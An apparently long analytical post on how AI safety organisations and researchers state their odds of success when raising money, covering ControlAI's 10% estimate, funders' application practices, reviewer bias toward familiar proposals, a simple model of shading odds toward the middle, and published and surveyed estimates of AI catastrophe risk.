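How much this matters depends on the donor's catastrophe odds. If they are 20% without a ban, and a ban would remove the whole risk, a 10% chance of a ban lowers the odds by two percentage points. A 10% chance of an arms race that doubles the risk would cancel that out. For a donor who starts at 95%, the same chance of a ban lowers the odds by 9.5 points, while a 10% chance of backfiring raises them by half a point at most. Amadori's view is close to the second donor's, and Amadori describes mass awareness as "an absolute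 requirement" for a ban rather than the result of an expected-value calculation. Somebody who believes that would presumably run the campaign even if the chance of a ban were 1%, so the 10% figure matters more to donors than to Amadori.

### The argument over the 10%

Many of the critics on LessWrong objected to the number rather than the plan. One thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances and asked for a forecasting record, either from prediction markets or from past annual reports showing that ControlAI had usually predicted its own costs and results correctly. A second critic called the title clickbait because the only argument for it was a footnote about gut feeling, and asked why the larger budget gave 30% rather than 3% or 0.003%.

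One of the authors answered that two of them had guessed independently and both had come close to 10% and 30%. This author had started by giving each barrier a probability, then worried that people can push any estimate down by adding more steps, and went with gut feeling instead. Going through the steps had still lowered the author's guess a little.

The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence, because colleagues with the same information and hopes often agree, and people tend to pick round numbers like 10% and 30%. The worry about adding steps is partly right, since six steps at 90% each give 53% and twelve give 28%. But someone who splits a 90% step in two should give each half about 95%, which leaves the total unchanged. The remedy is to raise the individual probabilities, not to discard the calculation. The author didn't publish the product of the steps, so readers can't tell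 whether it was 9% or 0.9%.

The exercise lowered the author's guess. This is weak evidence that the 10% wasn't simply the most attractive number available, though readers have only the author's word for the change.

Other commenters defended gut estimates as a normal way to express confidence on LessWrong. One thought that demanding a forecasting record came close to concern trolling. This commenter argued that success in prediction markets may have little to do with running a charity, and that a dishonest founder could fake a good record by opening several accounts and showing off the luckiest. The same commenter still found it odd to put such a concrete gut number in the title of a fundraising post.

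The defenders were right that a number is better than "long shot" alone, which could mean 1% or 20%. A donor who thinks the true figure is 1% can now see how much they disagree with ControlAI. The critics were also right that readers who see a probability in a title expect the post to explain it, and this post mostly explains how ControlAI would spend the money. "Why not 3%?" is a good question, but asking it doesn't show that 10% is too high.

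Asking for a forecasting record was also reasonable, although nobody has a record of predicting international bans on a technology like this. A record of smaller forecasts, such as how many lawmakers would sign a statement, would at least show whether ControlAI tends to be too hopeful.

The authors changed the title, and the critic who had called it clickbait thought the new one much better. "Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget" is arguably bolder. It leaves out that the authors expect to fail nine times in ten, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that $50 million a year is enough. One of the defenders made a similar complaint. The 10% and the 30% are still in the post, but a donor now has to read some way into it to find them.

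### What has happened since

ControlAI has a record of getting politicians to sign up to its campaigns. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza compared its British campaign with eight others, using figures up to 5 May 2026. With about three staff working on it and no contacts at the start, ControlAI had signed up 125 parliamentarians in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers probably the closest match, managed about 45 a year. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author disclosed that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

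These results are only weak evidence about the 10%. The 125 signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. The eight other campaigns were all well known and relatively successful, so they can't show how often campaigns like this fail. lgonza also compared sign-ups rather than changes in the law.

The comparison also gives some idea of the opposition. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In the US, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. That is over three times the $50 million budget, so the hope of avoiding a tug-of-war looks optimistic. Miotti says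 the estimate already allows for more industry lobbying, but it was published without a probability for each barrier, so readers can't see how large that allowance is.

Progress towards a ban has been faster than a sceptic might have expected. By September 2026, according to Amadori, more than 70 British politicians were calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, which is much closer to ControlAI's goal than the earlier statement was. That month Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in both the US and the UK that would ban it. Many bills never become law, but these are a reason to raise the odds somewhat, mainly for the fourth and fifth barriers. They provide little evidence about whether China would join.

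ControlAI doesn't seem to have announced how much the appeal raised, or to have revised the 10% in light of the bills. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, reports more than 400 lawmakers briefed, up from the 279 that Miotti (2026) gave in March in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. The appeal included some predictions that donors could check, such as growing from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million supporters within a year. But that prediction assumes a $50 million budget, so if ControlAI raises much less, missing the target won't show that the forecast was wrong.

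## How funders ask for and read success odds

ControlAI volunteered its 10% estimate of success. The main alignment funders mostly ask applicants to describe a plan in words, then have staff or advisers judge how likely it is to work, so many applicants never have to state any odds. A confident description can mislead a funder as badly as an inflated number, and it is harder to check against what happened.

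### What applicants have to provide

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, issued a *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. Researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Those who got through sent their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. Staff expected that a short video call would usually be enough to settle a small grant, but for larger ones they wanted to talk through their biggest concerns. The request doesn't mention a probability of success at any stage.

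Applicants also had little reason to exaggerate the danger, because the funder had already stated the risk in the call. Its two worries were misaligned agents at about human level and superintelligent systems that defeat today's safety methods. The funder warned applicants that staff might ask how a proposal related to these worries.

Project Tailwind, the 2026 call for founders, is similar. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the call tells founders that they need a theory of change, an account of how their work would reduce the risk. Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, so applicants have to mention the danger but gain little by exaggerating it. Odds of success come up only for the largest grants, from $20 million to $200 million or more, which should have "a meaningful likelihood of success", a phrase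 that one founder could take to mean 5% and another 50%.

The smallest Tailwind grants, from $200,000 to $2 million, pay for 9 to 18 months of testing an idea and building a team. A founder at that stage only has to promise to find out whether the idea is good, and can put off forecasting whether it will make AI safer. Coefficient also warns founders that the outcome they are working toward, a catastrophe that doesn't happen, is nearly impossible to measure.

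Manifund at least makes applicants write about failure, by asking for its most likely causes and outcomes. Transluce and Kosoy answered frankly, and Forethought listed mistakes such as missing a crucial consideration. But Manifund doesn't ask how likely failure is, and applicants don't have to take the question seriously. One applicant, whose paper had already been accepted at conferences, replied that the project had been a success. Frank applicants may look riskier than those who dodge the question, even if their odds are the same.

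The Long-Term Future Fund, which expects most of its grants to go to reducing existential risk from AI, is part of EA Funds. According to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, applying for anything from $1,000 to $500,000 takes less than an hour. That suits a student who needs a few thousand dollars, but it leaves little time to carefully forecast a project's odds of success.

Even a good forecast of a project's odds would leave out most of what a funder wants to know. A description of the fund on Granted AI, a directory of grants, warns donors that organisations have to rely on proxies, such as whether their researchers are making progress or the public is becoming more receptive to their ideas. Nobody can reliably tell whether success on these proxies will improve the long-term future.

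### A price for each hundredth of a percentage point

A funder can try to compare different projects by setting a limit on what it will pay for a given cut in the odds of catastrophe, usually measured in basis points (0.01 percentage points each). The limit should reflect what else the money could buy, now or later. If a proposal costs more per basis point than the funder's other options, the funder should turn it down and either fund one of those or save the money until something better turns up.

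A funder can set the bar by comparing AI work with ordinary charity. Suppose the best alternative saves a life for £5,000. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, cutting its odds by one basis point saves 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, so it is worth up to £4 billion. Counting future generations makes it worth far more. But a donor who has already decided to spend on AI risk should compare a proposal with other work on AI risk, which may be much cheaper. In about 2022, people interested in effective giving offered rough guesses, many of them between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, though some were far outside that range.

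Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes cutting steps that delayed grants "clearly above our bar", but doesn't state that bar as a price.

An applicant who knows the bar can calculate the minimum odds of success a project needs. These are the project's cost divided by the value of success, which is the bar multiplied by the resulting reduction in catastrophe odds, in basis points. For the Alder Lab's $2 million project, a sceptical grantmaker might think a working test would lower catastrophe odds by only 0.002 percentage points, or 0.2 basis points, after allowing for other teams. At $100 million per basis point, a working test would then be worth $20 million. The lab would need at least a 10% chance of producing one, and its stated 30% is well above that.

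| Bar per basis point | Project odds needed if success removes 0.2 basis points | Project odds needed if success removes 2 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 40% | 4% |
| $100 million | 10% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% |

Suppose the founder privately puts the odds at 3%. At the $100 million bar, the founder has a clear motive to write 10%. But the founder could also keep the honest 3% and claim that a working test would remove 0.7 basis points instead of 0.2, which also clears the bar. The second distortion is safer because people will eventually find out whether the test works but will never measure how many basis points it removed. A funder who checks only the project odds may push applicants to exaggerate the benefit.

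A bar also gives no reason to prefer odds below near certainty, since a project that is sure to work always passes more easily than one that might not. If funders use bars like these, the bars could help explain the lower limit of the fundable middle but not the upper one.

Funders' bars may not explain much about the odds applicants state, even at the lower edge of $100 million per basis point of risk removed. The Alder Lab would remove 20 basis points for $2 million by its own figures, or $100,000 each, a thousandth of what the bar allows. ControlAI would also pass easily. For a donor who thinks a ban would remove a 20% risk, the campaign's 10% chance of success puts the cost at $250,000 per basis point for a year's budget. ControlAI could have put its chances at 1 in 4,000 and still met the bar, so it had no reason to inflate the 10% to meet a bar at that level.

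When a proposal passes by that much, the bar may be too lenient or the applicant may have overestimated the benefit, and a grantmaker can't tell which from the arithmetic. It may make more sense to apply a bar to a whole category of work, such as lobbying or interpretability, than to a single project whose effect is too small to estimate.

### Funders who expect most projects to fail

Some funders want applicants to take on projects that will probably fail. In the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failing, as long as success would be valuable enough. The idea comes from venture capital, where a few very successful companies pay for all the investments that fail.

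*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, takes the same approach. Its example is a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely but that could have an outsized influence on them. The fund compares itself to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm rather than a typical philanthropist.

This relieves some of the pressure to overstate a project's odds, because 5% can be a good answer. It can even create the opposite pressure, since an applicant with a safe, useful project may want to make it sound more daring than it is. Every applicant also has a reason to exaggerate the possible win. Venture capitalists have a partial defence against this because they eventually learn how much each company is worth, but a funder trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe may never learn which of its grants were hits.

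Hits-based funders can also be selective about long shots. In its 2025 call for technical work, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for entirely new ways of aligning superintelligence because it saw an "important and salient possibility" that no approach then under discussion would be enough. But it listed these "moonshots" among the three research areas, out of 21, that would have to meet a high bar, and it encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid those three.

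Coefficient has since become more willing to make large grants. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will scale up alignment research. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A large grant isn't necessarily risky, though, and Irving had led safety research for years. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

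Public research funders have tried to attract risky proposals too. Some awards in the US National Institutes of Health's High-Risk, High-Reward Research programme don't require preliminary data, and the European Research Council asks for high-risk, high-gain research. But asking for risk doesn't guarantee that reviewers will reward it. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) compared the council's applicants by how often their past papers had combined ideas in unusual ways, as a rough measure of risk-taking. Applicants with a history of such papers were less likely to get funding, especially early in their careers, even if they had also written very highly cited papers.

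### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

That finding could have another explanation, such as weaker proposals from the more adventurous applicants. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment that avoids some of these problems in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They organised a real grant competition for medical research at a leading university and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers. Each reviewer scored 15 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores.

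Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by medical keywords that had not appeared together in earlier work. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The second result is quite convincing because random assignment sent the same proposal to reviewers both near to and far from its subject. The first is less convincing because novelty can't be assigned at random, and some very novel ideas may have been bad. Boudreau and colleagues thought reviewers were more likely struggling to judge new ideas than protecting their own interests.

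Discussion among reviewers may add to their caution. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports on two further competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw other scores, which the researchers had randomly set higher or lower than the reviewers' own. Reviewers lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also looked for more weaknesses. A bold proposal that divides opinion would therefore tend to lose points when its reviewers share their scores.

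Journals seem to treat novel work differently from funders. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Journal reviewers can see whether a strange idea worked, while grant reviewers have to guess, so researchers who take risks may do well with journals but struggle to get the money to start.

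All these studies measured novelty, which doesn't determine how likely an idea is to fail, and none asked applicants for a probability. They still suggest that an applicant with an unusual alignment idea has a reason to describe it in familiar terms, and no one could detect that change in wording from the stated odds.

The studies also looked at academic panels, while a typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The first $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. With so few people involved, one harsh opinion is less likely to drag down the rest, but an applicant depends more on who the grantmaker is. If five funders judge an unusual proposal independently and each has a 20% chance of liking it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. But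 alignment has few large funders, and they often know and rely on the same experts.

### Do funders discourage ambition?

*Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), posted on LessWrong in May 2026, raised the question of whether alignment funding has this problem. Braun, who works on interpretability, wished that the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and blamed "job and funding incentives" for discouraging ambition. Braun wanted to thank the people who had taken on ambitious projects that failed, including some whose failure many others could have predicted.

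Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push people towards whatever problems are important at the moment. He didn't really agree about funding, and thought LessWrong readers were too credulous about new ambitious research directions. He was glad people had tried the Alignment Research Center's work, but couldn't name an ambitious direction that needed stronger incentives.

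Shlegeris also thought the attempt to reverse-engineer AI models, probably the field's most popular ambitious project, had been bad for AI safety overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. On this view, an ambitious project might fail, and its ambition can also attract too many people and make them careless about what they claim to have achieved.

Braun replied that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. Coefficient seemed to be trying to overcome this, and a wider variety of funders would help. Braun didn't know whether grantmakers could fix the problem, and thought it probably affects every research field. When Shlegeris pointed out that Steven Byrnes, one of Braun's examples, had funding, Braun agreed that ambitious researchers can get it. But Byrnes could probably earn at least ten times as much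 doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

After Braun clarified this, they disagreed more about whether the unfunded work is any good than about how funders behave. Braun values theories of deep learning and of agents more than Shlegeris does, and a funder with Shlegeris's views would reject proposals for such work even with perfect information about their odds. Shlegeris may also see the funding system at its best, since Coefficient staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Neither had figures on how many ambitious proposals funders reject.

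The exchange suggests that stated odds are likely to mislead when a project's goal is distant. Milestones make a project easier to evaluate, so the applicant has a reason to give the odds of reaching a nearer goal, such as publishing three papers, and omit the odds that the papers will lead to the intended theory.

### Getting the odds from somebody else

Funders can also get their estimates from people other than the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked applicants for a long written attachment to help its reviewers understand a request. But its grants depend on Tallinn's and the advisers' estimates of what extra money would do, so a group could get the first $500,000 it asked for but not the second. Those estimates come closer to measuring the difference a grant would make than the project's odds of success do.

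Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, comes from the organisation that runs LessWrong, and its founders had already built software for SFF. In *The commons without the tragedy*, the founders argue that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Lightcone therefore keeps the application light and pays outside evaluators to recommend grants. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied and so had no chance to misstate their odds of success.

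Funders can see records of the evaluators' debates and recommendations, which should help them learn whose judgement to trust. They can also see almost all the evaluations before committing any money. But evaluators earn 2% of whatever funders entrust to them, or $40,000 on $2 million. An evaluator who thinks hardly anything in the field will work may attract less money than one who is moderately hopeful. The pressure to give moderate odds could then reappear among the evaluators, though their visible records should weaken it.

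An AI system can also do some of the forecasting. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how the company FutureSearch used automated web research to make estimates for a set of AI safety proposals, without contacting the applicants. Each forecast covers one specific outcome, and FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* compare the odds of that outcome under different amounts of funding. The difference between those odds is an estimate of what the money would add, and applicants seldom provide one.

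One of the forecasts covers AI Digest, a group that runs a public experiment with AI agents. FutureSearch concluded that the group would survive with or without the grant, because Coefficient and wealthy individuals already support it. A donor might have found that conclusion more useful than the probability itself. The main uncertainty was how strictly to interpret the outcome. The forecasts can miss a serious warning sign if it barely changes the odds of the chosen outcome, so FutureSearch advises donors to investigate further before giving.

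One person who answered Chen's questions in October 2026 thought that AI systems were already superhuman at forecasting and suggested using them to estimate the odds of a crash at Anthropic. Those odds also matter to applicants, most of whom estimate their project's chance of success on the unstated assumption that the next grant will arrive. If a crash has a 10% chance and would end the Alder Lab's project, the lab's estimate of success should be 27% instead of 30%. The correction is small for one lab, but a crash could end many projects at once, so a funder can't treat their risks as independent.

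Matching grants let a funder rely on other donors' judgement without asking anyone to estimate the odds of success. In MIRI's 2025 drive, any of SFF's $1.6 million that other donors didn't match would have gone back to Tallinn. SFF also wants to encourage a wider mix of funders, so it rewards groups that ask for a match. If few people give, SFF may be less keen to fund the group next time, although a poor response could also mean that the group is bad at publicity or that its work is hard to explain.

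A match often fails to double the difference a small donor makes, though it sounds to the donor as if it will. One person involved with SFF guessed that without the match, SFF would have given MIRI less, though "not a lot less". Any money that went back to Tallinn might also have gone to another good project. Once a drive passes its matching limit, as MIRI's did, another donation brings in no more matching money.

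## Testing whether stated odds are pulled toward the middle

The main funders seldom ask applicants for odds, so most published odds are volunteered. ControlAI gave 10%, and Salamon's four guesses in 2009 came to about 7%. Yudkowsky thought two of Salamon's guesses looked suspiciously moderate, but people can arrive at a moderate number for several reasons besides trying to please a donor.

### Four ways to arrive at moderate odds

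If the stated odds are accurate, well-informed people who gain nothing from the answer should give similar figures, and about one in ten projects given a 10% chance should succeed.

Selection could produce the same published figures if people with more extreme views left, never joined or failed to get funded. The founders who remain would then give the same odds in public as in private.

Some people may be hedging by giving a moderate number because they are unsure. People sometimes say "50%" to mean "I don't know". Hedging should show up in anonymous surveys as much as in fundraising appeals, and the answers should shift when somebody rewords the question.

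Groups may instead distort their stated odds, moving them toward the middle to raise money. Only this explanation predicts that the same person will give more moderate odds in an appeal than in private. The gap should also widen when the group is short of money.

Published figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because any of them could produce the same 10%s and 30%s. The explanations can also combine. Distortion is easiest when people are least sure of the odds, because a founder who can't tell whether they are 2% or 20% can publish 20% without feeling dishonest.

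### How far a group might shade its odds

A small model gives some idea of what distortion would look like. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how donors respond to different odds or how much groups dislike misstating them.

Suppose a group privately puts the odds of solving alignment at t and publishes s. Let the strength of its appeal be s(1−s), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The group also faces a penalty of c(s−t)² for misstating its belief, through guilt or the risk that someone finds out, where c is larger for more scrupulous groups.

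The group does best by publishing the s that maximizes s(1−s) − c(s−t)². The slope is 1 − 2s − 2c(s−t), which is zero when s = (0.5 + ct)/(1 + c). The best report is therefore a weighted average of 50% and the group's real belief t, with weights in the ratio 1 to c.

| Private odds (t) | Published odds if c = 1 | Published odds if c = 9 | Published odds if c = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 7% | 3% |
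| 10% | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 86% | 89% |

At c = 9, a group that believes the odds are 2% publishes about 7%, more than three times its real estimate. A group that believes they are 90% publishes 86%, a change few donors would mind. The same willingness to shade does far more damage to low odds, which donors to long shots depend on.

Donors would need to know c to work out a group's private estimate from its published one. At c = 9, for example, a published 10% corresponds to a private 5.6%. Donors don't know c, though a published 10% implies that c is at least 4, because the lowest figure a group would publish is 0.5/(1 + c). If donors mark every 10% down to 5.6%, they penalise groups that published their true estimates and give them a reason to start shading too.

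The model also assumes that donors like middling odds best. That may be roughly true of solution odds, but Exley's students valued a donation more the likelier it was to succeed, so the pressure on stated project odds should usually be upward, even above 50%. The model's penalty for misstating odds is also crude. It is no larger for stating 2% as 7% than for stating 50% as 55%, although anyone who later checked the group's record would find the first much more misleading.

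The biggest omission is probably that real groups don't have to publish a number. They can say nothing, quote the odds of something easier, or exaggerate how much good success would do. Some founders also have no exact private estimate to misstate.

### Odds that technical researchers have published

Few technical alignment researchers publish odds of success. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstraction, gave his in *The Plan* (2021). Paul Christiano gave several figures in *Returning to ARC* (2026), about his return to run the Alignment Research Center. In notes to a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the danger that would remain if AI companies followed a particular plan.

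| Who and when | Stated odds | What the odds refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2021 | Better than 50% | One research plan works before AI kills everyone |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, if labs follow the plan in the talk and deploy transformative AI within ten years |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 10% | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete |
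| Christiano, 2026 | 20–30% | Existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before broadly superhuman AI |
| Christiano, 2026 | From 20% to 19.6% | An example of how far ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of takeover |

None of these was a fundraising appeal, and Transluce and Kosoy, who were asking for money, gave no odds. So we can't tell from the table whether technical groups adjust their odds in appeals. The more obvious pattern is that they leave odds out. The launch statement for a new research nonprofit, *Sequent* (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues), describes a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail", which is a fair warning but is consistent with almost any odds.

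The writers in the table still faced some pressure. Christiano was trying to hire people, and a good researcher choosing a job also wants a serious problem and a decent chance of solving it. If Christiano wanted to impress recruits, the last figure in the table was an odd choice, because a cut from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, which sounds like very little beside a 10% chance of a breakthrough.

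The two numbers are reasonably consistent. Suppose success would halve a 20% risk. A 10% chance of that is worth one percentage point on average, so 0.4 points would mean that about 40% of the benefit depends on ARC doing the work now. Christiano also counts some smaller ways ARC might help, so the true share would be a bit lower. Few groups publish both their project odds and the difference they expect to make.

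Readers still got confused. Christiano described the effect as reducing risk by "a couple percent", and reading that as two percentage points would make ARC's work look five times as valuable. One commenter didn't understand how a takeover could be fairly likely even if existing methods work, when Christiano seemed to put the overall risk at only 20–30%. Christiano explained that companies might apply good methods badly, and that people might avoid a takeover even if the methods fail. The chance that existing methods fail is close to Christiano's overall odds of takeover, but a footnote calls this "a bit coincidental".

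Shlegeris cared more about the tone than the number. He regretted that the talk had sounded "way too blasé" about a 10–20% chance of takeover, a risk he thought totally unacceptable for companies to impose on the world. People can make a risk sound smaller or larger without changing their estimate, and comparing published numbers would not reveal this.

### Wentworth's updates

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), one of several regular updates on the plan, Wentworth explained that "better than 50/50" had been an outside view that allowed for unpleasant surprises and people's tendency to underestimate how long things take. Wentworth had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, based on a gut feeling about the rate of progress, when the median guess for human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away.

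Wentworth's published odds were more cautious than that gut feeling. Distortion from fundraising could explain the difference, but so could an honest attempt at accuracy, because most ambitious projects overrun. So a gap between a private hunch and a published figure doesn't always mean that fundraising influenced the figure.

Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments, but the 2022 update also reported that this "basically didn't happen". Natural abstractions are roughly the concepts that any intelligent system would find useful. Theoretical work had gone faster than expected, however, and Wentworth ended the year slightly more optimistic.

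By then, others were repeating the number. A podcast episode, The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), introduced Wentworth to listeners worried about AI "running amok" as someone who thought we had better than even odds of aligning it. That combination of danger and hope is close to ideal for a fundraiser, and Wentworth didn't have to distort his views to provide it. Hosts, journalists and donors can all select for moderate odds by choosing whom to publicise.

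*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) contains no odds. It describes the search for the next foothold as "wide open", and one commenter thought that progress looked slow compared with how close Wentworth had claimed to be. Wentworth may have dropped the odds after becoming less confident, or to focus on the technical problems, which take up most of the post. Without a revised number, readers can't tell which.

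Wentworth's original odds also make it hard to believe that published odds are moderate because they are accurate. According to the 2022 update, Wentworth and Christiano had converged on roughly the same problem by early that year. Yet Wentworth gave odds of better than 50%, and Christiano later gave 10%. *ELK shaving* quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2022 that Christiano's schemes "have no chance of working in real life" before somebody builds AI that destroys the world.

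These three estimates were made years apart about different versions of the work, and Wentworth's target was more ambitious than ARC's. But if the evidence pointed clearly to moderate odds, people who had studied the problem this closely should disagree less. One of the estimates may still be right, but nobody will know until the projects succeed or fail. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach won't work, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

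### A programme that stated conditions instead of odds

David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, won a large public budget for a plan whose success he described mainly in terms of the conditions it depended on. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains that the plan was to build a very detailed mathematical model of the world and then prove that an AI system would avoid catastrophe within it. Kolly and Segerie called the plan "crazy" but thought an unorthodox plan was better than none.

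ARIA, the British research agency, gave Dalrymple a programme to run. In a later review under their post, one of the two authors put its funding at about $74 million over four years. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) listed three things to demonstrate: a shared language for models and proofs, AI systems that people can verify with it, and a valuable real-world use. Dalrymple believed that if all three succeeded, the programme would have found a workable path to safe transformative AI. A reader could agree with that whether they put the chance of all three succeeding at 2% or 60%.

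The reviewer still admired the plan but thought it was "probably not going to happen in time", mainly because prototypes were missing and it would be hard to get countries to cooperate.

Dalrymple's published views then changed in a way that a need for money does not easily explain. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that they would more likely than not select no team for a planned phase of machine-learning research. AI was improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA cancelled the phase within days of the application deadline and worked on broadening the mathematical tools instead.

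This is a rare example of the upper edge of the fundable middle, where paying for the abilities no longer made sense because they seemed likely to arrive anyway. It is also an example of selection, because a group hoping to do that research would have disappeared from the field without anyone misstating the odds.

Dalrymple has also become less worried about catastrophe. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports that Dalrymple now finds it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Dialogue*, Dalrymple argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models had learned what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. According to ARIA, Nora Ammann has since taken over as director of the programme. If selection is at work, people who worry less will leave safety work,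 but Dalrymple may have left the role for another reason.

### What researchers say anonymously

Anonymous surveys should reveal distortion in stated odds, since nobody raises money by answering one. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, sent two questions about existential risk from AI to about 117 people who worked on the subject, and 44 replied. On the question about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median answer was around 30% and the highest was 98%.

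The published figures, Christiano's 20% and Shlegeris's 10–20%, are a little below that median, although Shlegeris's assumes a particular plan. If researchers were pulling their published odds strongly towards 50%, those figures should be noticeably higher than the anonymous ones. Two published figures are too few to settle the question, and the survey is five years old. The people who replied may also differ from the majority who didn't.

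MIRI offers a better comparison because its five researchers' answers, from 66% to 98%, came from the same survey. At c = 1, someone who privately believed 98% would publish 74%. MIRI's later public position is that catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments step in. That wording shows no sign of such a large shift, though it is too vague to rule out a shift of a few points.

Researchers outside the safety field give lower odds. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Safety researchers may give higher odds because people who take the danger seriously are more likely to work on it. But they have also spent more time studying it, so the difference doesn't show which group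 is right.

The same survey contains the best evidence of hedging. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely the same disaster was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, double the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many respondents evidently didn't have a firm number in mind, and the wording influenced their answers.

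Hedging doesn't always pull answers toward 50%, though. Most of these researchers had probably thought less about extinction than Bensinger's respondents, yet half of them gave 5% or less on the broader question. Unsure people may be drawn to whatever figure sounds normal among their colleagues, which could be 5% in a university department and 30% at a safety nonprofit.

Both surveys included questions about catastrophe, but none about how likely respondents' own projects were to succeed or how much difference those projects would make. Groups have the strongest reason to inflate those two figures, so the surveys weaken the case for distortion only where it was least tempting.

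### Money raised on extreme odds

MIRI gives extreme odds and still raised about $16 million with an appeal that called the default outcome "lethal". That total includes its 2025 drive, which has closed, the matching funds, and two large gifts that followed. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that groups have to moderate their claims about risk to raise money.

The MIRI case is a weaker counterexample on the odds of a solution, because MIRI didn't state them. Nobody knows whether the same donors would have given $16 million to a group that put humanity's chances at 1%. Yudkowsky came closest to giving odds that low in 2022, when MIRI wasn't holding fundraisers.

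ControlAI went further by publishing its own odds of 10% alongside a claim that everyone dies without a ban. But it hasn't published a fundraising total, so we can't tell from its appeal whether donors accept such odds.

ARIA could fund Dalrymple's programme because a handful of people there liked the plan, and two donors supplied most of the money in MIRI's drive. Even if most donors prefer moderate odds, a group that states extreme odds can survive by finding one rich donor who agrees. The pull towards the middle should therefore be weaker for groups that need only a few large gifts, and stronger for those that must satisfy many donors or a cautious committee.

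Extreme optimists offer no such counterexamples, since they seldom ask for money. That leaves selection as the best-supported of the four explanations, at least in that it clearly happens. MIRI scaled back alignment research after concluding that it was going too slowly, and ARIA dropped work that seemed likely to get done anyway. But two organisations' decisions don't show how much of the moderation in published odds comes from selection.

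### The missing comparison

The evidence that stated odds are pulled toward the middle is weak, but nobody has tested for this with the right data. A researcher would need to compare the private and published odds that the same people gave for the same precisely defined event, and include people who were raising money at the time.

Comparing the odds in appeals with those in a separate anonymous survey would reveal shading only if the shading were large. In the model, shading shrinks the spread of published odds to c/(1 + c) of the spread of private odds. At c = 1 it halves the spread, and if answers roughly follow a bell curve, a test with fewer than 20 figures from each source would have an 80% chance of detecting it. At c = 9 it shrinks the spread by only a tenth, and the same test would need about 700 figures from each. Technical groups have published far fewer comparable odds of success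 than that.

Comparing each person's published odds with their private ones would require far fewer people, but the choice of participants would matter. At c = 9, a founder whose private estimate is 2% would show a gap of about five percentage points, while one at 50% would show none. Averaging the gaps across everyone could also hide the effect, because low estimates would move up and high ones would move down.

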